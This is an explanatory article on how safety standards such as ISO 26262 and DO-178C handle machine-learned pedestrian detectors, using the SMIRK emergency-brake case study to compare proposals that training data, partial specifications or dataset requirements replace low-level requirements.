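# Training data and partial specifications in place of complete requirements for machine learning

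## Safety requirements for software and how learned components are built

Safety standards for car and aircraft software rely on written requirements. Someone first writes down what the software must do, then adds detail in stages until a programmer can turn it into code. Other people then check the code against the requirements. But a camera system that uses machine learning to detect pedestrians gets its behaviour from many thousands of labelled images, and nobody writes down the rule that separates a person from a signpost. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed replacing the missing specification with the images themselves, partial rules, required error rates, or requirements on the whole car. Judging these alternatives requires knowing how safety engineers specify ordinary software and how developers train a detector.

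The main automotive safety standard, ISO 26262, dates from 2011 and defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". Its aviation counterpart for software is DO-178C. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and ISO (2018) expressly excludes nominal performance from the part on the concept phase. But a detector can run exactly as its developers built it and still miss someone. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of that kind. In December 2024, ISO added ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for road-vehicle systems that use AI (ISO, 2024). BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies it to an object detector.

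### One hazard, from the road down to the code

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete set of safety documents for SMIRK, an emergency brake that exists only in a driving simulator. A radar finds an object ahead, a detector classifies it from camera images, and the car brakes at full power if the object is a pedestrian. The designers deliberately chose a very small operational design domain (the conditions of road, weather, light and speed in which a driving function has to work). It covers only single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line.

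Under ISO 26262, safety work starts with hazards, which are events or system states that can lead to a crash. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), engineers rate the risk of each hazard and write a safety goal to mitigate it. They refine the goal into functional requirements, then technical requirements, and then separate requirements for hardware and software.

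SMIRK's top requirement is that the system shall start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This addresses the hazard that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. The "only if" addresses a second hazard, ghost braking, in which the car brakes hard for no good reason. One level down, radar software estimates the time to collision, and once that falls below four seconds, the camera component has to identify any pedestrian. Borg and colleagues checked the four-second threshold against braking distances. At 70 km/h, with the pedestrian standing still, four seconds corresponds to a distance of about 78 m.

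Each of these two parts now has a high-level requirement, a statement of what the software must do. The radar part can go a step further and get a low-level requirement. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, quote the DO-178C definition: a low-level requirement is a software requirement "from which Source Code can be directly implemented without further information". For the radar part one could write such a text in a minute:

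- Divide the distance to the object, in metres, by the closing speed, in metres per second.
- If the closing speed is zero or negative, return "no collision".
- If the result is below 4.0, send the latest camera frame to the detector.

Two programmers working independently from this requirement would write code that behaves the same way. The requirement is also a complete specification, since it defines the one correct output for every pair of numbers the radar may deliver. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, a practitioner explains that bigger functions need many low-level requirements, often in a hierarchy that mirrors the structure of the code. ISO 26262 uses its own names for these layers (software safety requirements, architectural design, unit design), but the progression from requirements to code is much the same.

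### Rigour in place of a measured error rate

The amount of safety work a hazard requires depends on its Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which engineers assign from A (the lowest) to D (the highest). They label a hazard QM if ordinary quality management can handle it. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, explains that the level depends on ratings of how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well the driver or others could still avert the harm.

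In one case from the same assessment, a driver leaves adaptive cruise control on while taking a tight exit ramp, and the car may hit the vehicle ahead. Severity is rated S3, which is high, but exposure is only E2 and controllability is C0 or C1, meaning that people can usually prevent the harm. Together these ratings give QM, which places the hazard outside the safety grades for this scenario despite its high severity. The standard bases the final grade on the worst scenario. Van Eikema Hommes found it unclear what evidence supported the controllability rating.

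SMIRK's two hazards show how much the controllability rating can matter. Borg and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as very high in severity but also high in controllability, because the driver can brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it, so it may well receive the stricter grade. Without an attentive driver, the missed pedestrian would no longer count as highly controllable either.

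Every safety requirement inherits the ASIL of the goal above it. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 methods in the software part of ISO 26262, from coding guidelines to test coverage, and how strongly each is recommended depends on the ASIL. The scheme doesn't require anyone to measure how often the finished software fails. It rests on what Salay and Czarnecki call a "safety assurance principle", which holds that if engineers develop software with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failure drops to an acceptable level.

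Hardware parts fail at random, so engineers can estimate a failure rate. A software bug is in every copy of a program from the first day and produces the same wrong result whenever the triggering input occurs. Van Eikema Hommes quotes DO-178C as saying that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error as one can for random hardware failures. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) recounts that in aviation, the software's grade, from Level A down to Level E, depends only on the worst effect that faulty software could have on the aircraft. The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, considers it a strength of ISO 26262 that a hazard's grade no longer depends on a failure rate, as it did in the parent standard IEC 61508.

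Still, this is an assumption. DO-178C leaves implicit most of the argument for why following it makes software acceptable, so Holloway and Graydon set out to write that argument down. They found it difficult to discern the warrants, the reasons why a given piece of evidence supports a given conclusion.

### Back up the other side of the V

Engineers draw the whole process as a V. The left arm runs down from safety requirements through design to code, and engineers verify each design step against the one before it. The right arm runs back up through testing, where engineers test increasingly large pieces of what they built against the matching level on the left.

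For the radar function, a unit test might check that an object closing at 10 m/s triggers an alert at 39 m but not at 41 m. Integration tests then check the radar, camera component and brake together. At the highest level of testing, Borg and colleagues ran the complete system through 38 basic scenarios. In 25 of them, a pedestrian was on a collision course and the car had to brake. In the other 13, the object was a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid, and the car had to avoid braking.

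Safety engineers distinguish verification from validation. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines verification as checking whether engineers built the system correctly, and validation as checking whether they built the right system. If four seconds turned out to be too late on a wet road, the radar function would still pass every unit test, and only validation could reveal the problem. Engineers can check that code matches a low-level requirement, but this doesn't show that the requirement itself is sound. Van Eikema Hommes reports that most software-related accidents come from flawed requirements rather than from code that departs from them.

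Traces connect the two arms. A trace is a recorded link between two artefacts, such as a requirement and a function. The simplest kind is a comment above the function giving the requirement's number. Aravantinos and Diehl give two uses for traces. If an engineer finds a routine in the radar software that suppresses alerts below 10 km/h and can find no requirement to link it to, the routine is either superfluous or, worse, an unwanted function. If a requirement about stationary pedestrians has no code linked to it, somebody probably forgot to write the code. Traces are valuable because somebody had to think about why the code is there, and because an outside assessor can follow the links in both directions, though the comment itself proves nothing, since anyone can type a number.

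### How developers train a detector

SMIRK's developers instead built its camera component using supervised learning, in which a program adjusts itself until its outputs match answers supplied by people or, in this case, a simulator.

The first step was to generate images in a simulator. Scripts ran 4,928 short scenes with a pedestrian and 100 with simple shapes, recording ten frames a second. The pedestrian scenes used eight human figures at various speeds, angles and distances. Each frame with a pedestrian was labeled with a rectangle around the person, called a bounding box. The simulator produces these boxes automatically and exactly, whereas the human annotators who draw them on images of real roads make mistakes.

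Next the developers chose an architecture, the fixed sequence of arithmetic operations that turns pixel values into boxes with confidence scores. They used an existing open-source one, YOLOv5s, which has 191 layers and about 7.5 million adjustable numbers. Most of these numbers are weights, the factors by which the network multiplies its intermediate values. Until the weights are trained, the network's output is noise.

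The loss function supplies the direction of improvement. It turns the gap between output and label into a single number. SMIRK's developers used binary cross-entropy, which for one yes-or-no judgement is

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if a pedestrian is there and 0 if not, and p is the network's score for "pedestrian". With a pedestrian present, a score of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a score of 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident errors are expensive. For each small batch of images the training software calculates how L would change with each weight w, and moves every weight a little way downhill:

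w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

with η, the learning rate, setting the size of the step. SMIRK's developers used batches of eight images and went through the training data ten times. What came out was a file of about 14 MB. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that the product of training is memory values and hardly code at all, because a developer wrote the code for the architecture beforehand and training leaves it alone.

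Developers split their images into a training set, which they use to update the weights, a validation set, which they use to compare versions and choose settings, and a test set, which they keep back until they plan no more changes. The SMIRK team used 27,843 validation images to choose 0.448 as the confidence score above which a box counts as a pedestrian. Unlike many teams, it also separated the sets by human figure. Training and validation used three adults, while the child and the construction worker appeared only in a final set, which engineers from another company used for testing after development had ended.

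Machine-learning developers use "validation" to mean a check during development, repeated as often as necessary, on data that influence the design, while safety engineers use it to mean evidence that the system is fit for its purpose. An excellent validation score therefore does not validate a model in the safety engineer's sense. Borg and colleagues call their final held-out images "verification data", which fits the safety vocabulary better.

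### Counting the errors

A detector can produce no box for a pedestrian, which is a false negative, or produce a box that matches no pedestrian, which is a false positive. SMIRK's testers counted a predicted box as a match if its overlap with the labelled box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered.

The counts below are invented. In this example, 1,000 of the 10,000 images show one pedestrian each, and all the false boxes fall in images without a pedestrian.

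| | Pedestrian present | No pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Box produced | 930 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) |
| No box produced | 70 (false negatives) | not counted |

Recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, is 930 / (930 + 70) = 93%. Precision, the share of its boxes that are right, is 930 / (930 + 10), or about 98.9%. The fourth cell is empty because every patch of road or sky without a box would be a true negative, and there is no sensible way to count them. Borg and colleagues therefore limit false positives per image instead of a false positive rate. The invented detector is exactly at two of their limits, 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 m and 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m.

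Precision also depends on the mix of images. If only 100 of the 10,000 showed a pedestrian and the detector behaved as before, it would find 93 of them and produce about 11 false boxes. Precision would fall to 89%, while recall would stay the same. A counted error is also not necessarily a hazard. Borg and colleagues show a box that covers too little of a pedestrian and so counts as a false positive, although braking for it would be right. A pedestrian missed in one frame may also be detected in the next, a tenth of a second later, so another of their requirements limits misses over runs of five frames.

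These percentages would be strange in a requirement for the radar function. If its unit tests failed seven times in a hundred, a programmer would have to find the bug, whereas the detector can fail that often and still meet its requirement.

An assessor can trace the radar function from the hazard to a line of code and back. The detector starts from the same hazard and safety goal, and it has a clear high-level requirement to identify pedestrians. But its code only describes layers of arithmetic, and with other weights the same code could find traffic cones. Several million weights make it a pedestrian detector, and nobody can trace any one of them to a specific requirement. Salay and Czarnecki doubt that anyone could specify "pedestrian" completely. Still, the developers gave the training software labelled images, an architecture, a loss function and a few settings, which were enough to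 produce the detector. This leaves the question of which of these artefacts, if any, serves as the low-level requirement.

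## The view that tasks such as pedestrian detection cannot be fully specified

One possible answer is that none of them does, because nobody could write a low-level requirement for recognising pedestrians in the first place. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, make the case roughly like this:

1. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers have a complete specification of every software component and can check each design step against it.
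2. A car that drives among people has to recognise human categories such as "pedestrian".
3. Rules alone can't define such a category. No set of conditions is true of every pedestrian and of nothing else, so people need examples as well.
4. A pedestrian detector therefore has no complete specification, and the assumption behind ISO 26262 fails for it.

Salay and colleagues say that functions such as pedestrian detection may be "inherently unspecifiable". They want the standard to relax its requirement for complete specifications where perception is involved, and they suspect that machine learning may be the only way to build these functions. They think the high-level requirement is sound and the problem starts one level down in the V model.

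### The gap in the refinement chain

Salay and colleagues credit much of this to *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, 2012). But that paper, by engineers from TÜV SÜD and Bosch, is about the models of the world that engineers rely on when they turn a safety goal into a technical requirement. It contains neither the pedestrian example nor a theory of human categories.

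An airbag must open in an accident and stay shut otherwise. Software can't measure "accident", so engineers substitute acceleration above some threshold in a certain direction. This specification is complete, because every reading has one right output, but it is slightly wrong, because a pothole can jolt a car as hard as a crash does. Spanfelner and colleagues cite a case that reached Germany's Federal Court in 2009, in which a pothole set off an airbag, which led to an accident. They call the model behind such a requirement oversimplified. Engineers can accept this error because crashes and potholes overlap only in a small range of readings, which they can study before they build anything.

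Engineers working on object recognition start without such a model. They have samples, perhaps thousands of hours of recorded driving labelled with the correct classifications, and they fit a general-purpose function to them. Spanfelner and colleagues call this an underspecified model, because nothing specifies the correct output for images outside the samples. They give the example of a straight line fitted to a handful of points from a sine curve. The line fits those points well, but no choice of slope would make it match the curve elsewhere.

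This leaves a gap between the safety goal and the software requirements. These requirements describe a general-purpose learner that would suit many other tasks, so an engineer who tests every untrained neuron against them learns only that each neuron works as a neuron should.

This supports the conclusion that developers of a detector begin without a complete specification, but it does not settle whether one could exist. Spanfelner and colleagues call the weaknesses of driver assistance fundamental and expect no future sensor or computer to remove them, because the variety of objects and traffic situations is endless. They make no claim about how words like "pedestrian" get their meaning. Salay and colleagues added that claim, which they took from psychology.

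### Evidence about human categories

Their source is a short review, *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization*, which Rouder and Ratcliff published in 2006. In rule-based theories, people sort things by applying an explicit rule, while in exemplar-based theories they compare a new thing with remembered instances. *An Eye-Tracking Study of Multiple Feature Value Category Structure Learning* also lists prototype theories, in which people compare the new thing with an average or most typical member. If the rule-based theory were true of "pedestrian", people would already have a specification in their heads, and someone would only have to write it down.

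Rouder and Ratcliff found that neither rules nor exemplars (stored examples) alone explained the experimental data. People used rules when the items were easy to confuse and exemplars when the items were distinct. Rouder and Ratcliff suggest that learners start with rules and switch to exemplars once they have picked up features that tell the items apart. This is much weaker than the premise it is supposed to support, because it describes how people sort things and does not show whether some rule would sort the same things correctly.

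The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in 1953 that the things we call by one word need not all share any feature. They may overlap like members of a family, so that A resembles B and B resembles C although A and C have nothing in common. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested this with 400 psychology students. They took six common categories, including furniture, fruit and vehicles, and picked 20 members of each. Each student saw six of these items and had a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 members. In the other two, none did. Even the shared attributes were often useless as definitions. For example, "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of many other things.

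But furniture and fruit are broad categories, and Rosch and Mervis chose them partly because the members of each have so little in common. They place "chair" and "car" at a separate, more basic level. "Person" seems closer to "chair" than to "furniture", so the result may not carry over to it. They also concede that an ingenious philosopher or psychologist can always invent defining attributes for a category.

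Two other papers give further reason not to infer from human behaviour that no rule exists. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* describes experiments in which participants received a perfectly predictive rule and still went by similarity to the examples, even when this led them to the wrong answer. People may therefore rely on examples even when a rule is available. *REFRESH*, a paper on modelling categorisation, reviews work showing that someone who is unsure which of several sharp rules is correct, and averages over them, will end up with a category that has blurred edges, so blurred edges don't rule out a sharp rule.

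The premise about human categories may well be true, but the psychology doesn't establish it. Engineers don't have to follow ordinary usage anyway. A requirement can stipulate that a person in a wheelchair counts as a pedestrian and a person on a motorcycle doesn't. But no programmer could write code from that stipulation, because it doesn't specify which arrangements of pixels are wheelchairs.

### Impossible, expensive, or only missing over pixels

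"Pedestrian detection can't be specified" can mean that no definition of a pedestrian exists even in principle, that writing one is possible but would take far too much work, or that one is easy to write in words but nobody can restate it in terms of pixels. People often fail to distinguish these claims, although different evidence bears on each.

The evidence that specification is difficult comes mostly from practitioners. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, reports that breaking down requirements for data and annotations can be very difficult, partly because the requirements depend on one another and several teams have to cooperate. Some learned components receive requirements they can't meet. The study attributes these problems partly to staff training, since data scientists without a software background often build these components.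 Better methods and staff training could reduce these problems, but they would not help where a complete definition is impossible.

The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) cites Merriam-Webster's definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", and suggests that a specification might use "person" instead, since that is closer to what the designers want. The new wording doesn't help the programmer, because the specification describes people and the camera produces pixels. The white paper calls this a "semantic gap" and observes that machine learning does best where the gap is large.

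A more detailed specification still doesn't define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) calls for a written concept specification that lists the states the detector must perceive, such as a pedestrian's pose, extent, motion and activity, along with whatever may affect perception, including lighting, occlusion, clothing and crowd density. A team could use such a list to plan its data collection. But "occluded" has to be translated into pixels just as "pedestrian" does, a difficulty that Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem.

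SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, helps separate the three claims. Borg and colleagues used the simulator's object catalogue to list every kind of pedestrian that can occur: men and women in casual or business casual clothes, boys in jeans and a sweatshirt, and male road workers. Within the simulator, then, "pedestrian" has a definition, and writing it took little effort. Since the simulator labels its own images, the right answer for practically every frame is known too. The team still had to train a network, because nobody can write the steps that lead from an array of pixels to "road worker, 60 m ahead". SMIRK's detector thus comes close to having a complete specification but has no low-level requirement. On a real road the list of pedestrians never ends, so the effort of specifying them is also an obstacle, but the missing translation into pixels would be enough to stop the programmer.

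Safety engineers have not given up on requirements despite these arguments. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues insist that explicit and concrete safety requirements should drive the work. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) survey the field and warn that traditional ways of writing such requirements may not apply well to machine learning.

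### Attempts to define "pedestrian"

A few researchers have tried to write the definition down. In a 2019 position paper, Rahimi, Guo and colleagues proposed extracting a "universally accepted benchmark" for concepts like "pedestrian" that developers could use to check a dataset for gaps. In *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) showed how this might be done.

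Barzamini and colleagues began with the lexical database WordNet, which defines a pedestrian as a "person who travels by foot". That leaves out people on roller skates or in wheelchairs. They therefore also collected words that often appear within four words of "pedestrian" in millions of digitised books, and kept the 135 closest to it in meaning. They also ran an object detector over 52,010 images from five datasets of pedestrians and other people, and used a second program to extract relations between the objects, such as "woman wearing shorts".

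The result is a long list of short statements, for example that a pedestrian may have a wheelchair, be blind or drunk, carry a surfboard, or ride a horse. Some entries are plainly mistakes, such as "pedestrian has-a motorist". Whether others belong depends on what the system is for. For example, the list includes pedestrians riding motorcycles, but SMIRK's designers count motorcycles as other traffic and exclude them from the operational design domain.

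Barzamini and colleagues don't claim that their list of statements about pedestrians is complete, and they say that proving completeness seems impossible. The statements describe what pedestrians can be like, but hardly any are true of all pedestrians or only of pedestrians, so one can't use the list to decide whether a new image shows a pedestrian. The method is also partly circular, because half of the list came from images in which a trained detector had already recognised people. The researchers decided by hand that ten of the detector's labels, such as "man", "girl" and "person", would count as potential pedestrians.

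The list was more useful for finding gaps in a dataset. Each of the five datasets produced statements that the other four lacked, from 6 for Caltech, one of the pedestrian datasets, to 250 for CrowdHuman, a general collection of images of people. Barzamini and colleagues then took 2,797 images with features missing from a dataset named CityPersons, added most of them to its training images, and retrained a detector, which scored higher than before. That comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because 395 of the 841 test images came from the same pool as the added images, and the original detector had never trained on anything from that pool. They also report that choosing images by the list worked better than adding images at random, which is stronger evidence for the method.

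### Braking for obstacles instead

The best objection to the whole argument, which Salay and Czarnecki raise themselves, is that an emergency braking system may not need to distinguish pedestrians from other obstacles. They say nobody can completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", but engineers could precisely specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" and program it with radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and ordinary signal processing. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a system that finds all obstacles also finds all pedestrians.

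They turned this idea into a proposed addition to ISO 26262, a decision gate that a team must pass before using machine learning. The team assesses whether a programmed component could acceptably implement the safety requirement and, if so, must program it. The team may need to split a component that has several requirements, programming obstacle detection, for example, and using machine learning only for the rest. Or it may strengthen a requirement until it can be specified, such as by replacing pedestrian detection with obstacle detection, provided that the system still does its job acceptably.

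The airbag engineers similarly used acceleration as a stand-in for "accident". A lower-level specification can therefore be complete even when the safety goal contains a vague concept, as long as engineers can find a measurable stand-in whose mistakes are tolerable.

"Obstacle" is easier to specify than "pedestrian" because sensors measure size and distance fairly directly, but it still poses problems. Spanfelner and colleagues describe an emergency brake that relies on radar alone. It may mistake drinks cans and gully covers for cars because the radar in their example doesn't capture height. They mention that designers could restrict the function to moving objects. In a system meant to protect pedestrians, this would also exclude anyone standing still.

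At 70 km/h, SMIRK's top speed, a car covers 10 m in about half a second and, if it brakes at 9 m/s², needs around 21 m to stop. At 30 km/h, it needs only about 4 m. The example's rule of braking for any obstacle within 10 m is therefore reasonable in slow traffic, but on a country road the car would brake too late.

Suppose the range extends to about 78 m, the distance at which SMIRK has to start identifying a stationary pedestrian. If the designers removed the camera and made the car brake for everything the radar reported, and the radar worked perfectly, the car would brake in every test scenario with a pedestrian on a collision course. It would also brake in every scenario with simple shapes, where it must not. The stronger requirement therefore worsens ghost braking, the hazard that SMIRK's learned component is there to prevent. More ghost braking would be acceptable for a slow delivery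 robot, which could stop for every cardboard box, but not for a car with traffic behind it.

Sometimes the planner, the software that chooses the car's path, has to know which obstacle is a person. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of a car that can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles. A more ordinary case is an object at the kerb that could be a post or a person. A person may step into the road, and the car should slow down before that happens. Spanfelner and colleagues explain that if the software relied on physical constraints alone, it could be sure that a collision was unavoidable only a few hundred milliseconds in advance. To brake earlier, it has to make assumptions about how the objects around it will behave, and those assumptions depend on what the objects are.

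The objection therefore holds for part of the task. A team can program a short-range brake that stops for anything solid, and keep the learned detector for decisions that depend on recognising people. Salay and colleagues also suggest limiting the learned component's choices to a "safety envelope" of known safe behaviours. Less then depends on the learned detector, although it still lacks a low-level requirement.

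Other tasks fall outside the argument. According to Spanfelner and colleagues, the physical models behind anti-lock brakes and stability control are complete enough for engineers to derive complete technical specifications from them. A team might also train a small network to reproduce the formula for braking distance, v²/2a, or a large table of precomputed values, perhaps to save memory. The formula or table gives the right answer for every permitted input, so an engineer can measure the network's error. The team would still have to justify the network at the decision gate, but it couldn't claim that the task has no specification. Conversely, a programmer writing a pedestrian detector by hand would have no better specification to work from than SMIRK's developers had.

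## The view that the labelled dataset takes the place of low-level requirements

Aravantinos and Diehl also think that engineers generally can't refine a requirement like "identify pedestrians" into low-level requirements. Low-level requirements give a programmer everything needed to write the code, but in a machine-learning project training software produces the part that matters. Aravantinos and Diehl say this software needs the training set, the architecture and what they call the learning configuration. They propose that these three together take the place of the low-level requirements.

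The learning configuration is everything else that affects training, including the loss function, the learning rate, the random seed (the number that fixes the network's random starting weights) and the software and hardware versions. Together with the training set and the architecture, it should determine one trained network. Someone with SMIRK's labelled frames, its YOLOv5s architecture and a full record of the settings should be able to reproduce the same 14 MB of weights. In that sense, these three items are stricter than the low-level requirements they replace, because two programmers working from the radar requirement would write different programs that behave alike.

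Engineers write ordinary low-level requirements by splitting a function into smaller functions and giving each a more concrete requirement. Aravantinos and Diehl give up on these requirements because some functions don't split up easily. The radar function splits easily into a division, a check for zero and a comparison. If pedestrian detection split up the same way, engineers could program the pieces and wouldn't need a network. They tried this in computer vision for decades, and then networks that found their own decompositions outperformed the engineers' programs. The requirements are therefore missing because of the function, and switching to another learning method wouldn't supply them.

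Under the proposal, low-level tests disappear along with the low-level requirements, and the test set replaces the high-level tests. Aravantinos and Diehl add that nobody can expect a network to pass every test in the set.

The dataset, architecture and configuration fit DO-178C's definition of low-level requirements, but people also use such requirements to review a design and check the code, which the definition leaves out. A colleague can read "if the result is below 4.0, send the latest camera frame" and object that four seconds is too short, or compare the code with the sentence and find a mistake. Reviewers can't object to a random seed in this way, and comparing the trained network with its training images doesn't help much either. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a trained model is "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, up to the limits of the model and the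 learning algorithm, so training can't count as verification. To review the dataset as a requirement, people need some way to tell a good dataset from a bad one.

### A written specification for the data

The National Academies write that "ML components are specified by their training data." But they also ask for requirements on how engineers collect the data and how good it has to be. Designers should state how much training data each component needs and which kinds of variation the data must contain. In this version of the view, engineers build the dataset and check it against a dataset requirements specification, much as they build and check code. Salay and colleagues had already described this arrangement in 2017.

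Salay and Czarnecki later turned this view into proposed additions to ISO 26262. A team would have to write requirements for its training, validation and test data, collect the data, and verify that the data comply. They borrow the method from black-box software testing, in which testers work without looking at the code. The team divides the possible inputs by their characteristics and draws samples from the different combinations. Riskier inputs should get more samples, so that the detector makes fewer errors on them.

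Here is a short invented specification for the training set of an emergency brake that, unlike SMIRK, also has to work at dusk and at night:

- Distance: 0–25 m, 25–50 m, 50–80 m.
- Light: day, dusk, night.
- Occlusion, the share of the person that something else hides: under 10%, 10–40%, 40–70%.
- Clothing: light, dark.
- Posture: upright, seated (including wheelchair users), crouching or lying.
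- Minimum for each combination: 100 labelled pedestrians, showing at least 20 different people.
- Minimum for each high-risk combination (night, dark clothing and less than 50 m away): 400 labelled pedestrians, showing at least 80 different people.
- Nobody who appears in the training set may appear in the validation or test set.

The five properties give 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 162 combinations, of which 18 are high-risk. The smallest compliant dataset has 144 × 100 + 18 × 400 = 21,600 pedestrian labels. The minimum number of people matters because a camera recording ten frames a second can collect 100 labels from one person in ten seconds.

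To check a dataset against this, the team tags every labelled pedestrian with the five properties and an identifier for the person, and a short program counts the tags. Four of the 162 results might look like this:

| Combination | Labels found / required | People found / required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, light clothing, upright, under 10% hidden, 25–50 m | 6,240 / 100 | 410 / 20 | Pass |
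| Dusk, dark clothing, seated, 10–40% hidden, 50–80 m | 112 / 100 | 9 / 20 | Fail |
| Night, dark clothing, upright, under 10% hidden, 0–25 m | 455 / 400 | 130 / 80 | Pass |
| Night, dark clothing, crouching or lying, 40–70% hidden, 25–50 m | 31 / 400 | 6 / 80 | Fail |

The team can now film more people, stage the missing scenes, generate them in a simulator or remove night driving from the operational design domain. Someone also has to check a sample of the tags by hand, since a wrong tag produces a wrong count. An outside assessor can repeat all of this and should get the same answer.

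The minimums in this example are arbitrary, but the National Academies describe a way to choose them. Developers first collect some data and plot a learning curve of accuracy against the number of training examples. Suppose a detector misses 16% of pedestrians after training on 5,000 images, 12% after 10,000 and 9% after 20,000. Each doubling cuts the misses by a quarter, so if the trend continues, 40,000 images would bring them to 6.75%, just under SMIRK's limit of 7%. Developers can only write this requirement after doing some of the training it is supposed to govern. The National Academies also want a separate team to write its own data requirements for verification and validation. If several teams working independently arrive at similar requirements, that suggests the requirements are valid.

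Even a dataset that passes every check may produce a bad detector. Aravantinos and Diehl proposed a breakdown of the operating conditions, similar in spirit to the list above, to connect single images to the high-level requirement. The safety conference SAFECOMP rejected their paper in 2019, and one of the reviews they appended to it objected that such a breakdown gives no confidence that the trained network will fulfil its high-level requirement. The objection applies to any dataset specification, because the dataset is checked before the network is trained.

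### How far practice has got

Engineers who write such specifications report trouble with the same entries that the invented example fills in easily. For *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people, mostly in industry, who work on machine learning for critical systems. Six of them described missing requirements on the variety of the data and missing criteria for when a dataset is complete. One recalled an instruction to collect data in varying weather and asked, "What does that mean?" Another asked how much of the data should be in darkness, in rain or in snow. A requirement that images must contain a road did not specify what kind of road. Some teams choose their data by habits that nobody has properly documented.

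Ten interviews can't show how common these problems are. But Heyn and colleagues also presented their conclusions to six other requirements specialists, who all agreed that researchers should find new ways to specify variety and completeness.

Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at Qualcomm offer more concrete requirements in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025). Their framework, revised in 2026, follows ISO/PAS 8800 and gives the dataset its own V-model, from requirements through design and collection to verification and validation. Engineers also look for hazards in the dataset by combining its contents with guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong". For example, combining "no" with pedestrians at night describes a dataset that lacks them.

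One of their requirements is that the training and validation sets contain at least 10,000 images, all of them annotated. Another is that labelled pedestrians be at most 70% hidden. Anyone can apply these tests, but useless datasets can pass them. Ten thousand annotated frames of the same empty road would satisfy the first requirement. A dataset in which nobody is hidden would satisfy the second, which sets no minimum. The second requirement also excludes a child who is three-quarters hidden behind a parked car. Abbaspour and colleagues expect reviewers to make sure that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the operating conditions, which is much harder than counting the images.

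### Where the definition gets written

The invented specification lists distances, clothing and postures, but it doesn't define a pedestrian. Annotators do that one image at a time, using written rules. The rules have to settle whether someone pushing a bicycle counts, whether a mannequin in a shop window does, whether the box should include legs hidden behind a parked car, and how small a figure has to be before the annotator may skip it.

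These choices directly affect the detector's behaviour. Suppose that, to save time, annotators follow a rule to skip anyone less than 25 pixels tall. Unless the developers mark those regions so that training ignores them, the loss function treats the people in them as background and penalises the network for detecting them. The annotation rule then acts as a requirement to overlook distant pedestrians.

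Labelling is also the best argument for the dataset view. An annotator can immediately follow the rule that wheelchair users count as pedestrians, but no programmer can turn it into code. Labels show which pixels the rule applies to in a finite number of images, although nobody can write down how to identify those pixels in general.

The labels contain mistakes that are hard to count. One example is KITTI, a widely used set of driving images. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) compares the original labels for 1,497 KITTI images with new ones that give each object a probability of being a pedestrian. With one choice of settings, the comparison found 384 errors against 896 original pedestrian labels. In 228 cases the original annotators had missed the pedestrian, and in 156 the box was inaccurate. But the total ranges from 4% to 76% of the original number of labels, depending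 on how probable and how tall a figure has to be to count, so anyone stating an error rate must first decide which figures should have been labelled.

Other re-annotations of KITTI have had similar results. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) keeps every object with a confidence of at least 50%, which raises KITTI's pedestrian count from 3,591 to 5,912 in the training images and from 896 to 1,469 in the validation images. Cityscapes, another driving dataset, changed only moderately when re-annotated in the same way, so KITTI's problems may not be typical.

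*From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) corrected 97 KITTI images by hand and added 430 labels, 425 of them for cars, so at most five were for pedestrians. If pedestrian labels were missing as often as in the 1,497 images, about 15 should have been missing from these 97. The paper did correct 42 pedestrian boxes. The sample is small and perhaps unusual, but the two teams may also have had different criteria for which pedestrians to label.

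Some labels describe the scene correctly but are wrong for the task the detector is trained to do. Among 39 faulty annotations in KITTI test data, *AutoVDC* (2025) lists labels for objects that are almost completely hidden from the camera, although they may be present in the scene's three-dimensional data. Such a label requires a camera-based detector to find something the camera can barely see.

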